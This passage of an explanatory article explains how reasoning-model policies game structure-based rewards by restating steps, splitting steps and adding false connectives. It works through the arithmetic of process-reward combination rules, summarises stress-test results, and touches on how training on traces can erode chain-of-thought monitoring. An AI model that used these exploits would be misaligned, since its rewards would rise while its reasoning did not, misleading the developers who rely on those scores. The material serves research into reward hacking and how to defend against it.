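# How language models game structure-based rewards for reasoning: restated steps, split steps and added connectives

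## Rewards for the structure of reasoning, and three ways to game them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train many of these models to write out their working before they answer a question in mathematics, programming or logic. This working is the reasoning trace, which much of the literature calls the chain of thought. The usual training method rewards the model when the final answer is right. Some methods also reward the trace. In these, a second model grades each piece of the working, or a program turns the trace into a diagram or a string of labels and computes a score from that. A structure-based reward is any reward that depends on the pieces of a trace or the links between them, and not only on the final answer.

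A model can raise such a reward without improving its reasoning or doing any new mathematics. In restatement, it repeats something already in the trace or the question. In step fragmentation, it splits one claim into several short steps. In connective padding, it adds words that signal inference, such as "therefore" or "hence", where it draws no inference.

### How training raises whatever scores well

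In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, makes attempts and receives a numerical reward for each. For a reasoning model, an attempt is a whole trace with its answer. After a batch of attempts, an optimisation algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly, so that the tokens of high-scoring attempts become more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less so. The update uses only the reward, so a trace that scored well because it had eleven steps where others had seven makes longer lists of steps more likely, just as a trace that scored well because its argument was sound makes sound arguments more likely.

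A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of traces for the same question, and the algorithm compares them with one another. Trace i, with reward r_i, receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens in traces with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in traces with a negative advantage. A cap limits how far a single update can move the policy, and a penalty usually keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself.

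This comparison can give a trivial bonus for structure as much weight as being the only right answer in a group. Suppose the policy writes four traces, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and only one answer is right. The mean reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the right trace receives an advantage of about 1.73. If all four answers are right, the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. But if one of those four traces also earns a bonus of 0.04 because its steps look better, the mean becomes 1.01 and the standard deviation about 0.017. That trace's advantage is again about 1.73, because its difference from the mean is divided by the standard deviation. Some later variants of GRPO omit this division, so the bonus yields an advantage of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for the lone right answer. With or without the division,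 once a policy answers a question reliably, only the reward for structure still distinguishes its traces.

### Why developers score steps as well as answers

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. It is attractive because a program can check the answer against a reference solution or run code against tests. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits. Such checks need questions with known answers or specifications, which many subjects lack, and feedback given only at the end of the trace is too sparse to improve the intermediate steps. For example, if a forty-step trace goes wrong at step 12, a reward of zero counts as much against the eleven good steps before the mistake as against the mistake itself.

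An outcome reward also does not distinguish sound working from unsound working that happens to reach the right number. Suppose one shelf holds two rows of three jars, another held five jars until someone took one, and the question is how many jars there are now. A policy that writes "a = 2 × 3 = 5; b = 5 − 1 = 5; a + b = 10" makes two mistakes that cancel and earns the full reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat this as a general property of training on checkable answers. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it encourages guessing and made-up reasoning. In their account, an evaluator compresses a rich objective into a single score, so very different behaviours receive the same score.

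Scoring the steps closes that gap, but the step score is itself only a stand-in for good reasoning, which leaves room for reward hacking: raising the measured reward without improving what the developers meant it to measure. Wang and colleagues connect reward hacking with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Early in training, a high score tends to go with real quality. Under strong optimisation, the policy drifts towards kinds of text that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features can dominate the score. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the measured reward counts as hacking only if it lowers performance on the true objective. The looser definition fits this subject better, because a restated line need not damage the answer,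 and only training runs can show whether restating does harm in the long run.

### Three families of structure-based reward

The best-known kind is the learned step scorer, or process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step of a trace. Liu and colleagues write this score as r_i = R(p, τ_1…τ_(i−1), τ_i), where p is the problem, τ_1…τ_(i−1) are the earlier steps, and τ_i is the step being scored. Human experts or automated methods supply the training labels, which can mean either that a step is correct in itself or that it is likely to help the trace reach the right answer. When training needs a single number, it can use the sum, mean, minimum, product or last of the step scores. According to the survey, PRMs are often better than whole-answer scorers at picking the best of several finished solutions to a multi-step problem. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning,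 where outcome-level rewards can outperform them and PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking. The survey links this hacking to noisy scores and possibly to a shortage of step-level labels.

Graph measures score how the claims in a trace connect and ignore most of the wording. In a reasoning graph, each point is a claim from the trace, and each arrow runs from one claim to another that it supports. A parser or a language model extracts the graph from the text. A formula then turns the graph's shape into a number, based for example on the longest chain of arrows or the share of claims that lead to the answer. The formula itself doesn't test whether any claim is true.

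Label and rule-based measures represent the trace as a sequence of roles. A classifier, or the policy itself, labels each step as a premise, a calculation, an inference, a check or a conclusion, and a rule scores the resulting sequence. The rule might require a premise before every conclusion. The simplest rules only check for surface features such as a required tag, a minimum number of steps or a word from a list. They take little compute and are easy to inspect, but a policy can satisfy many of them by changing only the form of its trace.

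### Where the cuts fall

A trace is running text, so a scorer using any of these measures must first divide it into units, called steps, usually at line breaks, sentence endings or tags. The policy writes these markers itself, so it can split one claim into two steps, sometimes by adding a single token. A scorer that adds up step scores then has one more score to add.

Liu and colleagues count the definition of a step among the open difficulties in training PRMs, because models write in such varied styles. They describe several alternatives to simple punctuation:

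- TVM gives a value to each token and so needs no boundaries between steps.
- CFPRM and HRM merge adjacent steps.
- ASPRM places the cuts automatically, by a model's confidence.

These systems were designed mostly to produce consistent labels or improve search rather than to resist gaming, but how they divide reasoning into steps still affects which exploits are available. Merging neighbouring steps should weaken fragmentation, since it may rejoin the two halves of a split claim, but it would do little about a claim restated twenty lines later. With cutting by confidence, an extra line break no longer forces a new step, though a policy might still learn phrasings that produce one. Connective padding needs no new boundary, so no method of cutting removes it.

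### One trace written four ways

The jar question illustrates the differences. The table shows a correct trace and three edited versions, each split into numbered steps at the line breaks.

| Version | Trace | Steps | Added connectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1) a = 2 × 3 = 6 (2) b = 5 − 1 = 4 (3) a + b = 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Restated | (1) a = 2 × 3 = 6 (2) b = 5 − 1 = 4 (3) a is 6 and b is 4 (4) a + b = 10 | 4 | 0 |
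| Fragmented | (1) a = 2 × 3 (2) 2 × 3 = 6 (3) b = 5 − 1 (4) 5 − 1 = 4 (5) a + b = 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Padded | (1) Therefore a = 2 × 3 = 6 (2) Hence b = 5 − 1 = 4 (3) a + b = 10 | 3 | 2 |

All four versions contain the same three calculations, in the same order, with the same results, including the final answer of 10. The logical dependencies are also the same: the total depends on both 6 and 4, which do not depend on each other. An outcome reward therefore gives the four versions the same score, and the policy would learn nothing from a GRPO group made up of these four.

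A structure-based reward may score these versions differently. The restated version has an extra step, and if a graph program routes the argument through it, the longest chain grows from one arrow to two. The fragmented version has two more steps than the plain one. In the padded version, a program that treats "hence" as evidence of support will draw an arrow from a to b that has no basis in the mathematics. Even a PRM that never erred about correctness would pass all fifteen steps in the table, unless it treated the two misplaced connectives as false claims about what follows from what.

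Researchers can make edits like these to finished traces and measure how the score changes. The score-inflation rate is the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10% after an edit that leaves correctness unchanged. If a scorer gives the plain trace 0.70 and the restated one 0.78, the rise is about 11% and the trace counts. If the restated trace gets 0.76, the rise is about 9% and it doesn't count. The correlation drop is how much the correlation between score and correctness falls after such an edit. If an edit adds the same amount to every score, many traces may pass the 10% threshold while the correlation stays the same, because the differences between scores don't change. An edit that mainly raises the scores of wrong traces makes the score a less reliable indicator of correctness.

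### The honest counterpart of each exploit

Good reasoning also restates earlier points, proceeds in small steps and uses connectives such as "therefore". A reward that penalized these features would also penalize careful reasoning, so each exploit needs a definition that separates it from legitimate use.

A useful summary brings together results that a later step needs. The sentence "a is 6 and b is 4" adds nothing directly below those two results, but after three pages of other work it could keep the policy from making a mistake in the final sum. Repetition is therefore useful when it helps later steps, by selecting from earlier results or carrying them forward.

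A careful small step isolates a place where the reasoning could fail. To compute 17 × 24, a model may write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. Each line is a separate calculation that could be wrong while the others are right, so each is worth checking. Step fragmentation adds boundaries between steps without adding anything worth checking. The difference is not always clear. In the jar example, choosing to multiply 2 by 3 and calculating the result could each go wrong, though either error is very unlikely. In a harder word problem, the same split would be good practice.

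The boundary is easier to state for connectives, which are accurate only when the earlier claims support the conclusion. In the jar trace, "Therefore a + b = 10" would be accurate because the total follows from the two earlier results. "Hence b = 4" is inaccurate because b would be 4 whatever a was. A reader can test a connective by removing the earlier claims and checking whether the conclusion loses any support.

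An increase in summaries or short steps during training therefore does not establish reward hacking, since the policy may have learned to use them because they help. The evidence has to show that the reward rose while the quality it is meant to measure did not.

### How far developers reward traces at all

Some developers have a reason besides padding not to base rewards on the trace. A trace written in ordinary language can reveal that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) argued that this way of monitoring models may be fragile and recommended that developers of the most advanced models consider how their decisions affect it. Those decisions include whether to reward the trace for its appearance.

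On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which offers initial guidelines for the structured safety arguments it wants developers to make before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring of it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" among the technical safeguards in OpenAI's post. A structure-based reward would conflict with this guideline because its grader has to see the reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so developers could still use a PRM to choose among finished answers after a model is deployed.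 They are also one company's statement of good practice, which OpenAI expects to revise, and they do not show what other developers do.

Keeping graders away from the trace may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its own trace, which the researchers use as an imperfect indicator that monitoring will become harder. Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead proposes deliberately rewarding traces in an extra training stage. The reward is based on mutual information, a statistical measure of how much the trace reveals about the model's output, and requires no labels or monitor. Bakker and Anwar report improvements in all three models they tested, whose traces had become harder to monitor. The reward does not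 depend on how many steps a trace has or how they connect, so it is not structure-based.

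## What the scoring arithmetic pays for

The combination rule, which turns a PRM's step scores into a single number, largely determines whether restating or splitting steps increases the reward. This can be worked out from the formulas alone, without training a model.

### One trace under five rules

Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of a correct trace 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. The second step scores low because it packs a lot into one line. The policy could add two restatements, which score 0.95 each because they repeat what the trace has already established. Or it could split the second step in two, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 because each half looks simpler than the whole. The scores are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that neither edit changes the score of any other step.

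| Combination rule | Original trace | Two restatements added | Weak step split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.817 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.272 |
| Last score | 0.8 | 0.8, or 0.95 if a restatement comes last | 0.8 |

Summing the scores rewards every step that has a positive score. The two restatements raise the total by 63% without adding any new mathematics. Ten would add 9.5, and there is no upper limit. Reinforcement learning uses a sum by default because it usually defines the value of an action as the expected total of the rewards that follow, with later rewards discounted. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame this default for much of the reward hacking that PRMs cause, since the range of a sum grows with the number of steps while a minimum stays within the range of the scorer.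 Discounting slows the growth but doesn't remove the incentive. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, an endless run of restatements would still total 9.5, compared with about 2.6 for the original four steps.

The mean is the total score divided by the number of steps, so an added step raises it only if it scores above the current mean. Splitting a step raises the mean if the two new scores add up to more than the original step's score plus the old mean. Here the new scores add up to 1.3, above the threshold of 1.15, so the mean rises a little.

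When a trace is scored by its weakest step, adding a restatement that scores 0.95 doesn't change the trace's score, because the minimum is still 0.4. Splitting the weak step replaces the 0.4 with higher scores, which raises the trace's score by 50%.

Even an accurate scorer has this weakness. Suppose the second step has a true probability of 0.4 of being right, and the policy splits it into two halves. The first half has a 0.632 probability of being right, and so does the second if the first is right. The probability that both are right is 0.632 × 0.632 ≈ 0.4, as before, but the minimum score rises to 0.632. If the policy split the step into five equal pieces, each would score 0.833 and the trace's minimum would be 0.8, the score of its final step, even though the original claim would still have only a 0.4 probability of being right.

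The product handles that case correctly, since 0.632 × 0.632 is about 0.4, the original score. In the table, the product rises slightly to 0.42 because the two halves score 0.7 and 0.6, which together are worth a little more than the whole step. Restatements lower the product, as does any other step that scores below 1.

Small changes to a formula can undo this resistance. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which concerns PRMs for questions about images, uses the geometric mean, the k-th root of the product for a trace of k steps. The root removes the product's penalty for length. On the example, a plain geometric mean rises from 0.714 to 0.785 with the restatements and to 0.771 with the split. The paper also tests a streak score, which adds the length of the current run of correct steps at each correct step and subtracts 1 at each wrong one. With a pass mark of 0.5, the original trace scores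 1 − 1 + 1 + 2 = 3, and two restatements at the end add 3 + 4. Rescaled to the range possible for a trace of its length, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.59. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) trained policies with several rules. One was the maximum, on the idea that a solution might need only one decisive step. Under that rule, a single restatement raises the example's score from 0.9 to 0.95.

Connective padding adds no steps, so it raises the overall score only if it raises the scores of the steps it is added to. If a "therefore" added 0.05 to each of the four step scores, their product would rise by a third, from 0.259 to 0.345, and the scores under the other rules in the table would rise too. A combination rule can't prevent this, because the edit raises the step scores themselves.

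### How developers choose a rule

The usual way to combine step scores depends on what a score means. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the product or the minimum makes sense if each score is the probability that the step itself is correct. Other PRMs learn from Monte Carlo estimates of how often a model reaches the right answer when it finishes the trace many times from a given step. Their scores already estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so multiplying several of them would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. The researchers found that the last score worked clearly better than the product or minimum for these PRMs, and the opposite for PRMs trained on labels from humans or from a language model acting as judge.

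*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) reports the same advantage for the last score, with a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, and notes that taking the last score effectively uses the PRM to score the whole answer. More recent papers vary in the rule they use. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last score did slightly better than the product. The experiments in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) use the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those that output other real numbers. *VersaPRM* (2025) considers the minimum, the last score and the average.

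Most of these comparisons test which rule best picks a right solution from several finished ones. The model that wrote the solutions had not been trained to score well under these rules, so the rule that picks best could still be easy to exploit in training.

The choice of rule also matters when interpreting any test of a PRM. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) averages the step scores of all five PRM-style models in its stress test, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum step score for the same model, because it was trained to locate the first error. For Skywork's PRMs, which estimate the probability of success, it uses the last score. A restatement that raises the Qwen model's average could leave its minimum unchanged, so any weakness a test finds is a property of the PRM and the rule together.

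### Inserting steps under the mean

*EST-PRM* includes a theorem on what insertions do to a mean. Let a trace have k steps with average score r̄, and insert m restatements with average score r̄_ins. The old scores add up to k·r̄ and the new ones to m·r̄_ins, so the new mean is

(k·r̄ + m·r̄_ins) / (k + m)

The old mean r̄ can also be written as (k·r̄ + m·r̄) / (k + m). Subtracting it leaves

change in mean = m / (k + m) × (r̄_ins − r̄)

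In the example, k is 4, m is 2 and the gap is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, so the mean rises by 2/6 × 0.20 = 0.067, as in the table. Whether the mean rises or falls depends only on the sign of the gap. If a scorer gives restatements less than the trace's average, adding them lowers the mean, which Shihab and colleagues state as a corollary.

The gain depends on the inserted fraction of the new trace, m / (k + m). As m grows, this fraction approaches 1 and the mean rises towards 0.95 but never exceeds it. Two restatements raise the example's mean by 8.9%, just short of the 10% needed to count towards the score-inflation rate. A third brings the mean to 0.836, 11% above the original. In a forty-step trace with the same original mean, two restatements would add less than 0.01.

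Low-scoring traces gain the most from added restatements, because they start furthest below the score of a restatement. For example, if two four-step traces have mean scores of 0.5 and 0.9, adding two restatements that score 0.95 each raises the first mean by 0.15 and the second by 0.017, narrowing the gap from 0.40 to 0.27. If every trace had the same length and received the same insertions, all the differences would shrink in proportion and the correlation with correctness would not change. In practice, trace lengths and the scores of inserted lines vary, so the insertions can also change which traces rank higher.

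### When an insertion changes the other scores

The proof holds the k original scores fixed. Yet the definition that Shihab and colleagues use makes each step score a function of the question and all the text up to that step, so an insertion can change every score that comes after it. If D is the total change in the original steps' scores, the full formula is

change in mean = [m × (r̄_ins − r̄) + D] / (k + m)

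In the example, the first term in the brackets is 0.4. If the restatements come after the second step and lower the scores of the next two steps by 0.2 each, D is −0.4 and the whole gain disappears. If they come before the second step and make it look better supported, raising its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean reaches 0.85.

In that second case, the minimum also stops being resistant to restatement. It rises from 0.4 to 0.6 without a split because the added text changes how the scorer scores the weak step. The theorem holds exactly only when all the insertions come after the last original step, where they can't change the scores a left-to-right scorer has already given.

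The reordering test in *EST-PRM* is evidence that a step's score depends on its context. The test rearranged steps that didn't depend on one another, and the average scores changed. Order doesn't affect a mean, so some steps must have scored differently in their new positions. For the same reason, a change in the mean doesn't by itself show how restatements scored. When the average falls after an insertion, the new lines may have scored badly, or they may have scored well and lowered the scores of the lines after them.

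Tiwari and colleagues found a related effect when they searched for strings of tokens that would raise a PRM's score on flawed solutions. Under the minimum rule, the Qwen model's score fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with 100 added tokens. They suggest that the rule prevented inflation because improving one step's score lowered others. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the rule's effect. The Skywork models, some of which were easier to fool, differ from Qwen's in training as well as in the combination rule, and they placed the tokens after the solution for Skywork but before it for Qwen.

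### Paying only for progress

All these rules reward a step for how good it looks. An older method, which grew out of a similar problem, rewards a step for how much it improves the situation. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a few numbers. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back therefore earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat this for ever. A policy that earns points for restated lines can likewise collect reward without getting nearer to an answer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*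 (2026) makes the general point that repeated bonuses per step can favour long attempts or delay their ending.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. In reasoning, a state is the question plus the text so far, and a natural potential is the chance of reaching the right answer from there. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

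F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a step that leaves the potential unchanged earns exactly nothing. In the bicycle example, the agent gains 3 points for moving forward and loses them again for moving back.

Added up over a trace of T steps, the bonuses telescope, which means that each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels:

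total bonus = γ^T·Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which policies are best, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the task. A flat bonus for each step does not have this form, so the guarantee does not cover it.

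To see the cancellation, treat 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8 as the potentials after each of the four steps, and 0.5 as the potential before the first. With γ = 1, the steps earn +0.4, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.1, a total of 0.3. Now insert a restatement after the third step. If the potential stays at 0.9, the restatement earns 0. If the scorer mistakenly raises the potential to 0.95, the restatement earns 0.05, but the next step takes the potential from 0.95 to 0.8 and earns −0.15, so the total is still 0.3. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same behaviour in loops, where single moves may earn positive bonuses but repeating the loop can't raise the total.

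This correction doesn't apply to a restatement at the end. If the restatement raises the final potential from 0.8 to 0.95, no later step cancels the gain, and the total bonus becomes 0.45. Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires it for tasks of finite length. The total bonus is then −Φ(first state), which the policy can't change because it depends only on the question.

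Without that step, telescoping can reduce the reward to a rule in the table. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) defines the potential as a learned score of the reasoning so far, set to zero for the bare question. The bonuses for a response then add up to its final score. The intermediate scores cancel, but the policy can still gain from anything that raises the final score, as under the last-score rule.

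### What a progress reward needs

The guarantee covers the total, and it fully affects the policy only if training credits each step with its own reward and all later ones. The restatement that was wrongly scored as progress then receives both its own gain of 0.05 and the later correction. Some methods credit a step only with its own change in potential, so the restatement keeps the 0.05 and the correction falls on the next step, which may be sound. These methods need a value function, meaning an estimate of how promising each state is, that does not rise on a restatement.

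*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives each segment of a trace an advantage that is the sum of the final outcome and a shaping term for that segment. It estimates the potential at the end of a segment as the share of correct answers when the policy is made to stop there and answer several times. In the main formula, the discount factor γ shrinks as a segment gets longer, down to a floor of 0.9. A restatement that leaves the potential unchanged therefore receives a small penalty, equal to (1 − γ) times the current potential. At half the reference length, γ is 0.95, so the penalty is 0.04 when the potential is 0.8 and 0.01 when it is 0.2. Repetition is thus penalized more late in a solution, when success is already likely.

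It is less certain that this estimate stays flat on a restatement. To save computation, Ai and colleagues keep the forced answers very short, for example 16 tokens. A line such as "a is 6 and b is 4" might well help a model answer within 16 tokens, even if the model wouldn't have needed it with more room. The potential would then rise on a line that adds nothing to the full solution. In their experiments on three models, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than with GRPO alone, and the traces used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. An effective penalty on repetition should shorten traces, but a token count doesn't distinguish restatements from other text.

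Ai and colleagues also criticise an earlier method, MRT, whose bonus for each step is the final outcome minus the potential before that step. If the answer is right and the potentials before the four steps are 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the bonuses are proportional to 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. The step that recovers from the drop to 0.4 gets the largest bonus. They argue that a policy could learn to take such detours to be rewarded for recovering from them. However, the step that caused the drop doesn't get the recovery bonus, so the formula alone doesn't determine how strongly training would favour the detour.

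The ideal potential is the true chance of success, which nobody knows. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) defines a shaping reward based on it, which would be positive along a valid proof, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. The paper treats this as a model of a good step reward and claims no formal guarantee from it. A learned potential raises a further difficulty if it changes during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed one, since the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when potential and policy change together. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to changing potentials, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* cautions that such results require a specific structure and don't cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

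### Penalties for repeats and extra steps

Developers can also penalise repetition directly. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), when a scorer checked only whether each sentence was faithful to the source text, the policy produced sentences that were correct but added no information. The researchers added a penalty that builds up only when several sentences return to the same earlier one. Penalising every sentence that resembled an earlier one would have punished useful steps in long traces, where related sentences are common.

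Another method, from *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), merges consecutive correct steps of a correct solution into one "thought" and gives the thought a single reward. With a pass mark of 0.5, the example becomes a correct thought, a wrong one and another correct one, and adding restatements among the correct steps doesn't change this. Splitting a correct step also earns no extra reward. But the policy can still increase its reward by splitting the weak step to get the doubtful claim past the scorer. If the two new steps score 0.7 and 0.6, both pass, and the whole trace becomes one correct thought.

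The crudest remedy is a fixed penalty per step. Shihab and colleagues test one to flag inflated traces, subtracting 0.02 from the score for each step. On the running example, this lowers the original mean from 0.75 to 0.67 and the restated one from 0.817 to 0.697, so restating still raises the score. The penalty would have to exceed 0.033 per step to cancel the gain. Yet even 0.02 can be much too harsh for long traces. In a forty-step trace with the same average, it is about four times what a restatement adds to the mean.

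Such a penalty also favours too few steps. If the policy wrote the whole example as one block and the scorer gave it 0.75, the score after the penalty would be 0.73 instead of 0.67. Multiplying the step scores also favours fewer steps, even without an explicit penalty. A careful trace of thirty steps, each scoring 0.95, has a product of 0.215, while the four-step trace with its doubtful second line has a product of 0.259.

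Leaving out a step can also raise the score. If the policy drops the second step of the example and the other scores don't change, the minimum doubles to 0.8, the mean rises to 0.867 and the product rises to 0.648, while the sum falls. In the extreme case, a trace has almost no content and so contains no errors. Tiwari and colleagues report that training against the Qwen model with the minimum rule pushed the policy toward such traces. Cheng and colleagues list traces with one step or none among the kinds of reward hacking they saw.

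*Beyond Token Length* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite incentive, in a method designed to shorten traces. A right answer gets a reward of 1, minus 0.01 for every step beyond the shortest right answer in the same group. A wrong answer gets 0, minus the same penalty for excess steps, with no bonus for being short. A blank line marks the end of a step. The four jar traces of the previous section, with 3, 4, 5 and 3 steps, would score 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 1.00. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies these small differences into advantages of about 0.90 for the plain trace, −0.30 for the restated one, −1.51 for the fragmented one and 0.90 for the padded one, whose two false connectives aren't penalized.

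In training, the policy first removed redundant steps, as intended, but later began to merge several steps into one paragraph, so the number of paragraphs fell while their average length grew. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by ending training once the outputs stopped getting shorter. A length penalty, such as the one in *SHAPE*, weakens the incentive to merge steps, since two half-length segments incur the same total penalty as one full-length segment if the potential does not change. This holds only up to the reference length, beyond which extra text in the same segment adds no further penalty.

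## Adding and splitting steps in finished traces

An editing experiment changes the form of a finished trace without changing its correctness, then scores it again. This can show that a scorer would reward the edit, but not that a policy would learn to make it, because no training takes place.

### The restatement test

Shihab and colleagues ran the most direct test of restatement, using 1,000 mathematics problems: 400 from MATH-500 (competition problems), 400 from GSM8K (school word problems) and 200 from the PRM test set that Song, Su and colleagues built for *PRMBench* (2025). Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five traces for each problem. In half of the 5,000 traces, the same model inserted one plausible mistake near the middle, such as a flipped sign, and continued from it to a wrong answer. The researchers removed traces they could not parse and edits that failed a human check, which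 left 4,687 traces.

The researchers included corrupted traces because measuring the correlation between score and correctness requires wrong traces as well as right ones. The corrupted traces would be of little use if a PRM could recognise them by their style. The researchers reviewed 200 of them by hand and judged that 98% kept the tone and formatting of the original.

Each restatement began with one of a small set of templates, such as "To summarise the progress so far", followed by a paraphrase of earlier steps. The printed example uses the same three calculations as the jar question, with one restatement after the calculation of a, another after the calculation of b, and the final sum last. Because the restatements come before later steps, they can change those steps' scores, which the insertion theorem in the previous section does not account for.

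Three annotators checked 500 edited traces without knowing which edit had been made or how the PRMs had scored it. The edits restated steps, reordered them, or added confident phrases such as "clearly". Restatement left the final answer unchanged in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning valid in 96.4%. The annotators saw only a sample, so a few faulty edits probably remain in the unchecked traces.

Five PRMs scored every trace before and after the edit, and each trace's score was the average of its step scores. For comparison, the researchers prompted a general model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to act as a critic. It gave a trace 1.0 if all its steps were correct and 0.0 if any step had a flaw.

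### Results by model

The table gives each scorer's correlation with correctness before and after the restatements, and its score-inflation rate.

| Scorer | Correlation before | Correlation after | Correlation drop | Score-inflation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.345 | 0.089 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.093 | 38.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.253 | 0.128 | 22.4% |
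| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.048 | 11.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | 0.159 | −0.059 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3 critic | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.010 | not given |

Restating raised the Qwen model's score by more than 10% on nearly half of the traces, even though this model had the highest correlation with correctness of the six scorers before the edit. Restating inflated Math-Shepherd's score on less than half as many traces, but Math-Shepherd's correlation with correctness fell by a third, the largest drop in the table. For Math-Shepherd and Skywork, reordering independent steps inflated scores on more traces (32.8% and 30.2%) than restating did.

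RLHFlow looks robust because its correlation was only 0.100 to begin with, so it had little signal to lose, as Shihab and colleagues note. Its inflation rate may be low because its scores were already near the maximum. When Song and colleagues tested a PRM from the same developer, it passed 95% of the sound steps but caught only 13% of the faulty ones. A scorer that passes almost every step gives most traces an average near the maximum, and a score above 0.91 cannot rise by 10% on a scale that ends at 1.

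The critic's small loss is also hard to interpret because the critic has only two possible scores, so an edit changes its score only by flipping the whole verdict. Shihab and colleagues treat the critic as a control and do not claim that prompted critics are generally better than PRMs. Prompted raters can also make the opposite mistake and score restatements too low. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated individual steps and judged restatements in the last fifth of a trace correct 43.9 percentage points less often than they were. The paper suggests that the model may penalise them for repetition or for depending on earlier steps. These restatements were part of the original traces, but a rater that underrates them would probably score inserted ones low as well.

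### How the average and the correlation can fall together

Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027 after the restatements, even though 22.4% of its traces gained more than 10%. An invented example with four traces shows how the average and the correlation can both fall while some traces gain.

| Trace | Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | right | 0.70 | 0.50 |
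| C | wrong | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| D | wrong | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The average falls from 0.60 to 0.55 because three traces lose points. One trace in four gains more than 10%, so the score-inflation rate is 25%. The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.64 because wrong trace D now scores as high as right trace B. A policy that writes traces like D would score higher by restating steps, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

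Shihab and colleagues say the average fell because the restatements scored slightly below the original steps, but lower scores on later steps would also lower it. Neither explanation accounts for the drop in correlation, because lowering every score by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged.

One way to lose correlation is through noise. The researchers prove that if an edit adds random changes unrelated to either correctness or the original score, then

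new correlation = old correlation × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

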